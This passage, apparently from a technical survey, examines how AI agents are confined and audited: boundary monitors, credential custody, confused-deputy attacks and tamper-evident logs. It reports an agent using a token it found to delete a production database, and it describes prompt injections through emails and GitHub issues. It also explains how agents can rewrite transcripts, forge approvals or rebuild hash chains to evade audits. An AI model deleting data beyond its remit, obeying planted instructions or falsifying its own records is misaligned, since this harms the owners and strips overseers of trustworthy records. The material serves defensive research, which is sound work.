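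The researchers measured authorization on AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. On a harder version of the test, where the attacker rewrites its instructions to get past the defence, the attack success rate fell from 52.4% to 8.8%. The attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

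None of these figures measures confinement. AgentDojo simulates its tools as objects in a program's memory, so their effects never cross a machine boundary. The researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event with the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument was the destination. At a real boundary the monitor receives only file operations and network requests, so authorization may work less well there. AgentBouncer's tests are more realistic in this respect, because the attacks ran as real programs and the researchers looked for their effects in the container or on the attacker's server.

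Both papers also report tests without a language model's judgement, in which the monitor refused everything the fixed rules didn't allow. The tests differ too much to compare the two systems, but removing the model's judgement had a clear effect on each.

| System and test | Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer, programming tasks | no defence | 99.41% | 71.47% |
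| | fixed rules only | 0% | 8.24% |
| | rules and model | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| Kairos, AgentDojo | no defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | fixed rules only | no measurable difference from the full system | 42.7% |
| | rules and model | 2.7% | 85.1% |

In both systems, the fixed rules alone stop most attacks, and the model's judgement lets the agent do its work. An owner who wants a provable claim therefore has to base it on the fixed rules. In Kairos, a rule that forbids requests to any address outside a short list would hold whatever the oracle decided. The researchers left such rules out of their tests because rules written with knowledge of the attacks would have blocked those attacks by construction.

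### What the assumptions do to a claim from the trace

Suppose the trace from Kairos shows three payment requests to the bank, and the owner concludes that the agent sent no others. This conclusion depends on the three assumptions behind confinement.

The first assumption is that the three channels are the only ways out of the virtual machine. If someone gives the machine a second network connection that bypasses the proxy, a script can use it to pay an invoice without producing an event. The assumption also covers only what crosses the boundary. Kairos doesn't mediate the virtual machine's own system files, which include the agent's tools and credentials, so a program can read a password there without producing an event. The trace therefore supports claims about what left the machine, but not about everything the agent read.

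The second assumption is that the link to the model provider counts as internal. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always releases it, so it observes the traffic without mediating it. If the provider isn't an intended recipient of the office's data, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests running the model on a machine with suitable access controls.

Even an honest provider can pass an agent's data to other outsiders, because some providers run tools on their own servers, as Anthropic does with web search. If an agent puts a customer's name into a search, the query goes out from the provider's computers, and at the boundary of the agent's machine it appears only as part of the exchange with the model. Checks at that boundary can therefore establish that the agent disclosed nothing to outsiders other than the provider only if such tools are ruled out, for instance because the owner has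 switched them off.

The third assumption is that the host and the monitor are sound. A program that escaped from the virtual machine and took over the host could pay invoices directly, change the policy or rewrite the trace, so none of the premises about the system could be relied on. Kairos leaves such escapes out of its threat model. A separate kernel helps, because the agent's programs make their system calls to that kernel, whereas programs in an ordinary container make theirs to the host's. But Kairos assumes that the isolation layer, the monitor and the host together are small enough to analyse, as Anderson required, which is doubtful for a modern host.

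### Why isolation works for every agent

An engineer usually tests `pay_invoice` without an agent on the machine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* identifies conditions under which the test results still apply once an agent is running, whichever model it uses. In the paper's design, the agent runs in a sandbox and can act only by requesting tool calls. A trusted program, the Airlock, executes a call only if the agent supplies a proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. The proof relies on a description of everything the tool might do, so the description must stay correct even when the agent is hostile.

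Take a tool $T$ and an input $i$, such as `pay_invoice` with 600 euros. Let $w$ be the state of the world, including the money actually in the account, and let $s$ be the recorded state, including the register of payments. For an agent $\alpha$, write

$$\widehat{E}^{\alpha}_{T}(i,w,s,w',s')$$

if a call that starts from $w$ and $s$ while $\alpha$ is present can reach $w'$ and $s'$ at some moment during the call. Write $\widehat{E}^{\bullet}_{T}$ for the same relation when none of the agent's processes is running. The paper calls these agent-free runs *reference executions*. The bank, other people and the clock carry on as usual in them.

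The isolation assumption is that the agent acts on the system only through the calls that the Airlock executes for it. It has three parts:

- Nothing else the agent does changes the world, the recorded state or the internal state of a running tool.
- The tool receives nothing from the agent except the input, which is fixed when the call starts.
- What happens during the call depends on the current world and recorded state, the tool's internal state and the input, but not on what the agent is computing.

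The lemma states that under this assumption, for every agent, tool, input and pair of states,

$$\widehat{E}^{\alpha}_{T}(i,w,s,w',s')\implies \widehat{E}^{\bullet}_{T}(i,w,s,w',s').$$

Anything that can happen during a tool call with an agent present can also happen with no agent running. So if an engineer shows that `pay_invoice` never pays more than its input in any reference execution, it won't pay more with any agent either.

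The paper's appendix proves this step by step. It treats a run as a sequence of steps, each taken by the tool, the host, the outside world or the agent. Call the world, the recorded state and the tool's internal state together the *protected part*. The proof needs two conditions:

1. A step by the agent leaves the protected part unchanged.
2. If a step by anyone else changes the protected part from $p$ to $p'$, then the same change is possible without any agent steps from every situation whose protected part is $p$.

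For any run with an agent, we build a reference execution that starts from the same situation. When the agent takes a step, we add nothing, since by condition 1 the protected part hasn't changed. When anyone else takes a step, we add the matching steps that condition 2 provides. By induction, the two runs have the same protected part after every step. The protected part includes $w$ and $s$, so the reference execution ends with the same world and record, which proves the lemma.

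For example, suppose the tool enters a payment in the register, the agent's script sorts a file, the bank accepts the payment, the script deletes a temporary file, and the tool records the bank's reply. Removing the script's two steps leaves an ordinary payment that the engineer could have observed in a test.

The assumption can fail, as in the earlier example where another program altered a payment waiting in the queue file. If the agent started that program, the agent changed the state of a running payment, which violates the first part of the assumption. A test without the agent would have shown the correct amount every time, but the lemma no longer applies, so that result may not hold for a run with the agent.

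Describing everything an agent might do during a call would not replace isolation. The description of `pay_invoice` would have to include the possibility that a script makes an unapproved payment at the same moment. No proof that the call keeps the contract could then succeed, so the Airlock would refuse every payment the agent tried to make. The refusals would protect the office from the calls the Airlock checks, but they wouldn't stop the script if it could really make such payments.

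The relations in the lemma describe which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If `pay_invoice` sometimes pays twice when the machine is slow, the engineer's description already has to include this, but an agent that keeps the processor busy might make it happen more often. The lemma also doesn't show that the engineer described the tool correctly. If `pay_invoice` settles a supplier's whole debt instead of one invoice, it does so with or without an agent. Isolation does mean that the office doesn't have to check the tool again each time it changes the model.

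Isolation is sufficient for this, but not necessary. An agent can keep direct access to a service if the descriptions cover every effect possible through that access and the contract still holds after any of them. Isolating the agent also doesn't restrict anyone else who can use the bank account. Restricting them requires custody, where only the monitor holds the credential.

### Lost meaning and distant consequences

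A check at the boundary loses some of the meaning that tool calls carry. Suppose the office manager approves invoices by clicking a link in an email. Following the link sends a GET request, and so does looking up a price. If the agent can read the email, its script can follow the link, and the monitor receives an event that differs from a harmless lookup only in its address and content. *Kairos* calls this the semantic gap. Decisions that depend on the missing information go to the oracle, so they are not covered by the system's guarantees, and researchers can only measure how well the oracle makes them.

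*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost meaning by translating system calls into more general actions, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that site". Its monitor runs each shell command in a temporary layer over the file system, records the command's system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It then checks the translated actions against a policy. If the policy allows all of them, the monitor applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

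In Tether's main example, the agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first because it keeps a label for every file, and the copy changes the report's label from public to sensitive. This is close to what R3 requires, since a customer file stays sensitive under a new name. In Kairos, by contrast, a label attached to a file's path is lost if the agent moves the data to another file before reading it.

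System calls don't show how a program used the data it read, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. In tests on two sets of programming tasks, it blocked every attack in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through things Tether can't trace in detail, such as background programs and databases, although Sistla and colleagues say it can detect and block these interactions. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. The result is therefore evidence that Tether can block attacks that depend on data flows it can trace, but it is little evidence that Tether would stop a script that pays the wrong invoice. Such a script may send no sensitive data and contact only the bank.

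Interpreting events better doesn't help with what happens after a permitted request arrives. Suppose the office uses an online automation service that has its own access to the bank account. The agent sends the service a request that the policy permits, and the service pays an invoice for 5,000 euros. The trace from Kairos records the request correctly, but the payment order goes from the service to the bank and never crosses the boundary of the agent's machine.

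All three confinement guarantees hold in this case, because they concern effects that leave the machine. Mediation is complete if the office has declared its effect class as "requests from the agent's machine", but not if the class is "transfers out of the office's bank account". In the second case, the office can't enforce R2 from the agent's machine unless it blocks the service or works out what every request to the service might trigger. The bank account is the only place that every such transfer has to pass through.

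## Checking at the protected resource

The office can put its check at the bank account instead of around the agent. Suppose the bank pays only on instructions signed with a certain key, and only the monitor has that key. Then neither a script on the office machine nor an outside automation service can pay anyone without going through the monitor. This arrangement, called *custody*, lets the agent keep its shell and an open network connection, because it can't use either to make a payment without the monitor.

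Custody protects one resource at a time. The office has to arrange it separately for the bank account, the mailbox and the customer database.

### The custody proposition

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which treats isolating the agent as sufficient for safety but not necessary, describes custody as complete mediation applied to the resource rather than to the agent. Its proposition about custody concerns a payment account. The monitor keeps a register of payment instructions, each with an identifier, a recipient and a spending limit. Let $s$ be the set of instructions in the register, and let $J(w)$ be the set of all instructions that the payment provider has ever been sent, by anyone, when the world is in state $w$. The proposition gives two conditions under which

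$$J(w)\subseteq s$$

stays true at every moment, so that the provider never has an instruction that is missing from the register:

- **H1.** Only the monitor's payment routine changes the register. It adds each instruction at most once, and nothing removes or alters an entry.
- **H2.** Instructions reach the provider only through that routine, which registers each one before sending it. Nothing else adds an instruction or changes its terms.

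Suppose the inclusion holds when the routine starts. Every instruction sent earlier stays in the register, by H1, and each new instruction is already in the register when the routine sends it, by H2. The inclusion therefore holds throughout the routine, and also between payments, when nobody sends anything. The register can contain an instruction that never went out, for example because the monitor crashed just before sending it, but this does not violate R2.

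The order in H2 matters because the provider may charge the account as soon as an instruction arrives. For example, the office may have paid 1,340 euros when the monitor sends an instruction for 500 but never gets the reply. If the monitor recorded payments only when receipts came back, its total would still be 1,340, and it could allow another 600, bringing the true total to 2,440. A monitor that registers the payment before sending the instruction has already counted the 500. When it tries again, it reuses the same identifier so the provider recognizes the repeat and doesn't pay twice.

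H2 doesn't mention the agent, so it also rules out instructions from employees, thieves and other programs. This makes it hard to satisfy, because it is false if a manager pays even one invoice by hand on the bank's website. It also depends on the provider, which must reject instructions that lack the key.

The register lists instructions, not charges, so if the provider adds a fee on top of an instruction's limit, the account loses more than the register shows.

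### The office's payments with and without custody

Suppose first that the office pays by card, and the card number is in a file that the agent's account can read. A hook checks every `pay_invoice` call, but the script in line 8 can read the same file and give the number to any merchant. It can also send the number to a stranger, who can use it even after the office has switched the agent off. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) calls such credentials bearer secrets, because whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits. The log then supports neither R1 nor R2.

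Now suppose the office cancels the card and gives a payment key to a monitor on a separate machine. The monitor applies R1 and R2 to every request, whether `pay_invoice` or a script sends it. When the script sends a request to pay 5,000 euros, the monitor rejects it because the payment would break both rules.

A script with access to the manager's mailbox could forge approvals, so the means of approving needs protection as much as the payment key does. In Ganesan's design, the manager approves high-risk actions with a passkey, a signing key that a phone or computer usually keeps in secure hardware. Each signature covers one specific action, so the agent can't reuse it for another. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's host that similarly accepts users' messages only if they carry a valid signature.

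| Rule | Card number on the agent's machine | Payment key held only by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, approval first | not supported | supported, if the agent can't forge an approval |
| R2, at most 2,000 euros | not supported, unless the bank caps the card | supported, if the bank charges no more than each instruction allows |
| R3, no customer files to outsiders | not supported | not supported, because the key doesn't protect the files |

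### Keeping the key away from the agent

Many agents have direct access to credentials. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, many frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, which the programs an agent starts can usually read. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access without sharing a password. In a 2025 attack, malicious versions of the software package Nx used AI tools installed on developers' machines to search for credentials, and collected 2,349 of them from 1,079 machines.

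A common remedy is a proxy that adds the key after a request has left the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, places such a proxy in a second container next to each agent. The agent sends its request to a local address without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't steal the key.

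Hiding the key does not by itself protect the account. If the proxy adds the key to every payment request it receives, the script can pay 5,000 euros through the proxy as easily as with the card. The proxy in *Caging the Agents* limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but limiting the size of a request does not limit the payment amount, since an order for 5,000 euros is only one character longer than an order for 500. For custody to support R1 and R2, the proxy has to check both rules before it adds the key.

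*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports tests of a commercial vault that works this way. Agent code named a service and completed an authenticated call without ever holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received none. All the requests to outside services were read-only, so the result is evidence that the vault keeps keys secret but doesn't show whether it would refuse a wrong payment. The paper lists the authorization of actions as a remaining risk.

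The key also has to be somewhere the agent's programs can't reach. *aiAuthZ* keeps its keys and policies in a separate trust domain from the agent's host. Ganesan proposes keeping keys in hardware that doesn't allow copying, but notes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature. A script that can't steal the key might still get the hardware to sign a payment. Ganesan's design therefore signs only for processes that its own software launched, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check.

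### Credentials that expire with the task

A system can also make a stolen credential less useful. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock describes a design by the network company Cloudflare in which a broker issues a token at the start of each task. The token names the agent, the person it acts for and the task, and it expires by the end of the task. It works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives.

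Two internet standards supply most of the mechanism. RFC 8693 lets a program exchange a broad token for a narrower one that records both the person and the agent acting for them. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, ties a token to a key and requires each request to include proof that the sender holds that key. Silverlock notes that this proof covers a request's HTTP method and address but not its body. Payment requests usually carry the amount in the body, so the proof for a payment of 600 euros would also fit a payment of 1,600. DPoP therefore doesn't supply the binding premise. Silverlock proposes that the harness finalize the complete request, have it authorized, and send exactly that request.

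In Ganesan's design, the signature covers the action and the address of the service. The agent's runtime takes the address from the live connection rather than from the model, so if an attacker lures the agent to a fake bank, the agent has no key that works there.

The evidence for both designs is thin. Ganesan has not built a full version, and Silverlock offers a worked example of Cloudflare's own design but no measurements. The diagnosis has independent support. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared between agents or poorly protected.

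### Limits at the service, and second interfaces

A service can enforce its own limits on every request, whichever program sends it. If the bank caps the office's card at 2,000 euros in total, R2 holds for card payments even with the card number on disk. R1 is harder to enforce this way because the bank has no record of the office's approvals, unless the manager confirms each payment directly with the bank.

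Such a limit has to apply to every interface the service offers. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The database was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a deletion request to Railway's API. The API deleted the database at once, whereas the same request in Railway's web dashboard would have waited 48 hours, during which the user could have undone it.

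The incident took nine seconds, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. A token that expired after ten minutes would therefore not have prevented it, but one with a narrower scope could have. PocketOS's founder said the company had created the token only to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, and concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice of scope obvious. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

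The office's bank account also has several interfaces. Besides the key that programs use, there may be a website with a password, a card, and direct debits that let suppliers collect money themselves. If the browser on the agent's machine has saved the website password, a script can pay through the website without the key that the monitor holds. The office has to put each interface under the monitor's control, switch it off, or rely on a limit that the bank applies to the whole account.

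### Data the agent has already read

The office can cancel a payment key at any time to stop the agent from making further payments with it. But withdrawing access to the database doesn't take back a customer file the agent has already read, because the contents remain in its conversation and perhaps in files it has written.

One solution is never to give the agent the data. In the main example of *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent arranges a trip and a visa for a family. The monitor holds the passport and sends it to the consulate when the agent asks, but the agent never receives its contents. Likewise, the office's monitor could attach customer files to emails for permitted recipients while the agent works only with the files' names. This supports R3 for tasks in which the agent doesn't need to read the files.

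If the agent needs to read protected data, the office can first close the exits through which the data could leave. Silverlock calls this mechanism a Trust Ratchet. When the agent requests the data, the harness holds back the response while the harness and the network controls remove the exits that the policy lists. The harness releases the data only after every component has confirmed the change, and the exits stay closed for the rest of the task.

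Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. The harness removes the agent's access to the processor's support desk before the agent receives the report. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, and the harness blocks the attempt. The agent can still post a summary to the finance team, but only as a status and numerical totals, with no free text.

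This works only if the agent's programs can't bypass the harness and the network controls. So for data the agent reads, custody has to be combined with a check at the boundary of the agent's machine.

### The confused deputy

A monitor that alone holds a key can still use it for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced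 the billing information.

The operating system did check this access. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own permission for SYSX, with no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Users would then give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

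An agent is in the compiler's position when it acts for its owner and reads text from strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to the office's. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The second agent's tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

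Ganesan describes a 2025 case involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker posted a malicious issue (a public comment about a project), and an agent that read it copied the contents of private projects into a public one. The agent's token covered every project its user could reach, so it permitted both reading the private projects and writing to the public one.

In the office, R1 and R2 limit the damage but don't rule it out. Suppose the manager approves the third invoice for 600 euros, and a planted email then gives the agent a new account number for that supplier. If the monitor checks only the invoice number and the amount, it will send the 600 euros to the thief. The monitor can prevent this by treating the approval as a capability that specifies the invoice, the amount and the account. The agent passes on only the approval's identifier, and the monitor pays exactly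 what the manager approved.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, no confused deputy can arise if each request carries a record of the authority it started with and a complete mediator ties the authorization to the operation and resource that actually result. These conditions are difficult to meet with a language model because it receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one text. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, relate confused deputy attacks to information flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted input can influence. FORGE and Kairos address the same question by tracing where the values in a request came from.

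An agent with several users can also confuse their authority when it answers questions. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob is not. If the agent summarizes a discussion using Alice's data and then answers a question from Bob, it may reveal the figures to him without making any forbidden request. Silverlock considers this problem unsolved.

### Whose payment was it?

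The owner can check R2 for the whole account against the bank's statement, but the statement may not show who made each payment. Ganesan counts this among the common failures of current credentials, because a service can't distinguish an agent from a person who uses the same credential.

Suppose the statement shows the three payments from the afternoon and a fourth of 5,000 euros. The monitor's register has only the first three, so the fourth didn't go through the monitor. The agent's script may have made it with a saved password, or the manager may have paid a bill by hand. If the script and the manager share a login, the two records aren't enough to tell which of them made the payment.

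The office can avoid this by giving the monitor its own key and having the bank record which key authorized each payment. A separate account for the agent's payments is better, because nobody else's spending counts towards its limit. For a shared account, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends reserving enough to cover everything the other account holders are allowed to withdraw, which is possible only if their withdrawals are also limited.

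Even a correct attribution doesn't explain why a payment happened. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions run under the agent's trusted identity, they produce "audit logs that appear legitimate", which delays detection.

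## Who can alter the log

The log can be misleading even if the monitor checks every payment. The program that writes the log may drop an entry or put two in the wrong order, and anyone with write access to the file can edit entries or invent new ones. The record premise rules all of this out, so the owner needs to know who can write to the log and what happens when a write fails.

### Missing and false entries

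A missing entry undermines the claim that something never happened, and a false entry undermines the claim that something did. An edited entry does both, because it replaces a true entry with a false one. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes missing entries from false ones in records of activity inside an operating system. A missing entry can break the trail an investigator is following, while a false one can implicate an innocent program.

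In the office, the effect depends on the kind of entry.

| Entry | If it is missing | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | a breach of R1 or R2 goes unnoticed | a compliant agent seems to have broken R1 or R2 |
| Approval | a proper payment looks unapproved | an unapproved payment looks proper |

A log that omits payments or includes false approvals can lead the owner to clear an agent that broke the rules. Omitted approvals and false payments only cause false alarms, which give someone a reason to investigate. An approval also counts as false if the log lists it too early, which can happen when the log groups entries by invoice.

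### Transcripts that agents can rewrite

An operating system's kernel writes an audit trail that the audited program can't change. Li and colleagues point out that coding agents lack this protection, because the harness keeps the transcript in files that the agent's own tools can modify. In bypass mode, the agent could rewrite its transcript under Claude Code and Codex CLI. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter rejected some shell syntax in the command, so the result is little evidence that the file is safe.

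The researchers also added a record to a saved session and then resumed it. All three programs passed the forged record to the model as a message from the user, in all eight runs of each program. The programs ignored records in the wrong format, so they check a record's format but not its origin. The researchers' first forged record happened to have the wrong format, and if they had tested only that one, they would have concluded that all three programs were safe.

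In the office, a forged message could state that the manager has approved a fourth invoice. An auditor would find an approval in the transcript, and the agent might take it as permission to pay. A false entry can therefore cause a violation as well as hide one. The test showed that the forged text reaches the model, but not that the model acts on it. A hook that keeps its own list of approvals would still block the payment. Li and colleagues don't consider the behaviour an exploit because it requires write access to the user's files, but an agent with a shell often has that access.

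### What a hash chain detects

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends append-only storage, hash chains and copies of the latest hash outside the system. It also reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, wants logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint. Write $e_i$ for the $i$th entry, $H$ for the hash function and $h_0$ for a fixed starting value. Then

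$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i),$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Here is a chain with three entries and made-up, shortened fingerprints.

| $i$ | Entry $e_i$ | Previous fingerprint $h_{i-1}$ | Fingerprint $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval, third invoice, 600 euros | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | payment, third invoice, 600 euros | 7c1e | 41b0 |
| 3 | payment, fourth invoice, 900 euros | 41b0 | e95d |

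The fourth invoice has no approval. Suppose someone tries to hide this by changing entry 1 to cover both invoices.

1. The altered entry now has the fingerprint b826, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e.
2. If the forger replaces 7c1e with b826 in entry 1, entry 2 still gives 7c1e as the previous fingerprint.
3. If the forger corrects entry 2, its own fingerprint changes too, and entry 3 no longer matches.
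4. If the forger corrects entry 3 as well, the whole chain is consistent again, but it ends in 5fa3 instead of e95d.

An auditor who kept a copy of e95d will notice the change, but one who has only the file won't. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 already form a valid chain.

Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records both allowed and refused calls in a hash-chained log. As Chinaei notes, changing an entry invalidates every later hash. But the hash function is public, so anyone who can rewrite the rest of the file can recompute those hashes in moments. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, but this protects the log only if the agent's programs can't write to ARM's files, and they usually can if they run under the same user account as ARM.

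A keyed hash makes rebuilding harder, because only someone with a secret key can compute valid fingerprints. But a program that takes over the log's writer also gets the key. Bellare and Yee's *forward integrity* method limits the damage by having the writer regularly derive a new key from the old one and erase the old one, so an intruder can forge new entries but not earlier ones.

Another defence is to *anchor* the chain by giving its latest fingerprint to someone else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this, but the office could email e95d to its accountant in the evening. If someone rebuilds the chain overnight, it will no longer match the accountant's copy. Entries written after the last email don't have this protection.

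None of these methods reveals an event that nobody recorded. If the script pays a fifth invoice directly, the three entries still match their fingerprints and the accountant's copy. If the writer records a false approval, the chain protects that entry from changes just as it protects a true one.

Some designs log fingerprints instead of the data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a chained record for every transfer of state in the harness, such as a tool result entering the conversation. The full content stays in a separate store, and the record holds its fingerprint. At an illustrative 512 bytes per record, the records for a run with a thousand transfers take up only half a megabyte. But if someone deletes an email from the store, the fingerprint can only confirm a copy that turns up elsewhere, not restore the text.

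### A chain that restarts at every boot

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' MCP tool calls from inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. After a decision, the gateway adds a record with the time, the agent, the tool, a fingerprint of the arguments, the verdict, the layer of checks that produced it and the previous record's fingerprint. The records form a chain computed with a secret key, and adding one takes 0.73 microseconds.

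The gateway is this fast partly because it writes records to memory first. The memory buffer holds about 30,000 records. When it is full, the system moves the oldest ones to storage at the next checkpoint. A power cut could therefore erase the record of a payment that had already gone through.

Each reboot also starts a new chain. Changing a record breaks that session's chain, but nothing links one session to the next. If the office restarts the machine at noon on Tuesday and someone later deletes all of that morning's records, the chains for Monday and Tuesday afternoon are still valid.

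As a remedy, Son suggests writing the latest stored record's fingerprint to permanent storage at every decision, but left this out because it would add about a millisecond each time. That is about 90 times as long as the gateway's fixed checks and record take together, but less than 0.3% of the 358 milliseconds its model-based check takes. An office that pays a few invoices a day would not notice the delay.

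The log has two smaller gaps. Son describes the gateway as recording every decision, but the published algorithm adds no record when it refuses a call because the model is unavailable. This omission would hide an attempted payment but not a completed one. The records also contain only a fingerprint of the arguments, so an auditor needs another source for the amounts to add up the payments for R2.

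### Anderson's requirements applied to recording

Research on *provenance*, the history of where data came from and what happened to it, offers a stronger design. Pohly and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to the collector, the program that records this history. If the collector is tamper-proof, it adds no false entries, and if the system always invokes it, no event is missing. If it is also simple enough to verify, people can be sure of both.

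Earlier collectors often intercepted system calls, which misses what the kernel does itself, such as starting the interpreter for a script, because the kernel makes no system calls. Hi-Fi instead uses Linux Security Modules, a set of hooks that run just before any access to files, network connections and other objects the kernel manages. Each hook writes an entry to a buffer, and an ordinary program copies the entries to storage. On the office machine, the script in line 8 would leave entries for the files it opened and the messages it sent, even though the harness logged only that the script started.

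The researchers tested Hi-Fi by releasing imitation malware on three virtual machines, and the record showed every kind of malicious behaviour they tried. Hi-Fi added less than 1% overhead to most system calls and 6% to file reads, the most affected. Hi-Fi's record remains accurate even if an attacker controls every ordinary program on the machine. An attacker who takes over the kernel can falsify new entries, but write-once storage can protect the old ones.

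Three years later, Bates, Tian and colleagues presented Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) in *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*. They assume an attacker who tries to delete records, insert false ones or find activities that the system doesn't record. LPM adds more than 170 recording hooks to the kernel, each placed after the corresponding security check and before the access itself. LPM records only operations that the check allows, and the kernel refuses any of these that LPM can't record. An attacker who exhausts the machine's resources to prevent recording will therefore bring the machine to a halt.

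Like AgentBouncer, LPM trusts the kernel. It also leaves failed attempts to a separate security log. That log matters for agents too, because a series of refused calls may be an early sign that the agent is following planted instructions.

Like Tether, LPM has to assume that whatever a program writes came from everything it read. But if the fingerprint of the program file matches a known good version, LPM lets the program supply the actual connections, such as which old image a converter used for each new one. A harness could use the same method to add tool calls to the kernel's record. The kernel would then record what the script did, and the harness would add the invoice number and the amount. The fingerprint doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over the harness after it starts. Reconstructing the connections later from ordinary logs is a poor substitute because, as *Provenance-based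 Intrusion Detection* (2018) notes, it is harder to ensure that the resulting history is complete or correct.

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, which introduces a later system called CamFlow, says that earlier monitors of this kind had not come into wide use. They were too slow, produced too much data, depended on outdated kernels or were designed for a single system.

### Where the writer sits and when it writes

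The program that writes the log must be out of the agent's reach. At a minimum, it needs its own user account, so that the agent's programs can't change its files or read its key. Running it in the kernel or on a separate machine is better. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) keeps its logs in append-only storage, in an isolated environment that agents can't access. Isolation ensures that nobody later edits the agent's reasoning, which these logs include, but it doesn't ensure that the stated reasons were the real ones.

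The program that decides whether an action may go ahead should also write the log entry. If a hook approves a payment and relies on a second program to log it, a fault in the second program can leave the payment unlogged. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a single controlling program decides on every change to the system's shared state and writes exactly one log entry for each decision, including refusals. Because only one program writes to the log, the order of the entries is also settled.

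A payment has to be logged before it is sent, for the same reason that the monitor in the custody proposition registers each instruction before sending it. The entry also has to be on storage that survives a crash, so a memory buffer like the one in Governed MCP isn't enough. A second entry can then record the bank's reply. If a payment has no recorded reply, the owner knows to look it up on the bank statement.

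Approvals need the opposite order. The monitor should record an approval only after the manager has given it, but before any payment relies on it. If the monitor wrote the entry when it sent the request and the manager then said no, the log would contain a false approval.

Pohly and colleagues had a similar problem with network messages. The existing hook for incoming messages ran when a program tried to receive one, which could be before anyone had sent it, so the log could show a message arriving before it left. They added a hook that runs after the message arrives but before the program gets it.

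If the monitor can't write an entry, it should refuse the payment, as LPM would refuse the operation. Under this rule, the agent couldn't have paid the 900-euro invoice on the afternoon when the disk filled up. But anyone who can fill the disk can also stop the office from paying its suppliers. The agent can do this by accident by saving large files, so the log needs storage that the agent can't use.

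## Showing that no path was missed

The coverage premise is that no effect in the declared class can happen without passing the monitor. Testing can refute this claim more easily than it can support it. Anderson's 1972 study makes this point about teams that try to break into computers. If a team gets in, the system is insecure, but if it fails, the system's security remains unknown, because another team might have found a way. Similarly, if an office spends a week trying to pay an invoice without passing the monitor and fails, it has only weak evidence that every payment from its bank account must pass the monitor.

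### Counting the paths in Governed MCP

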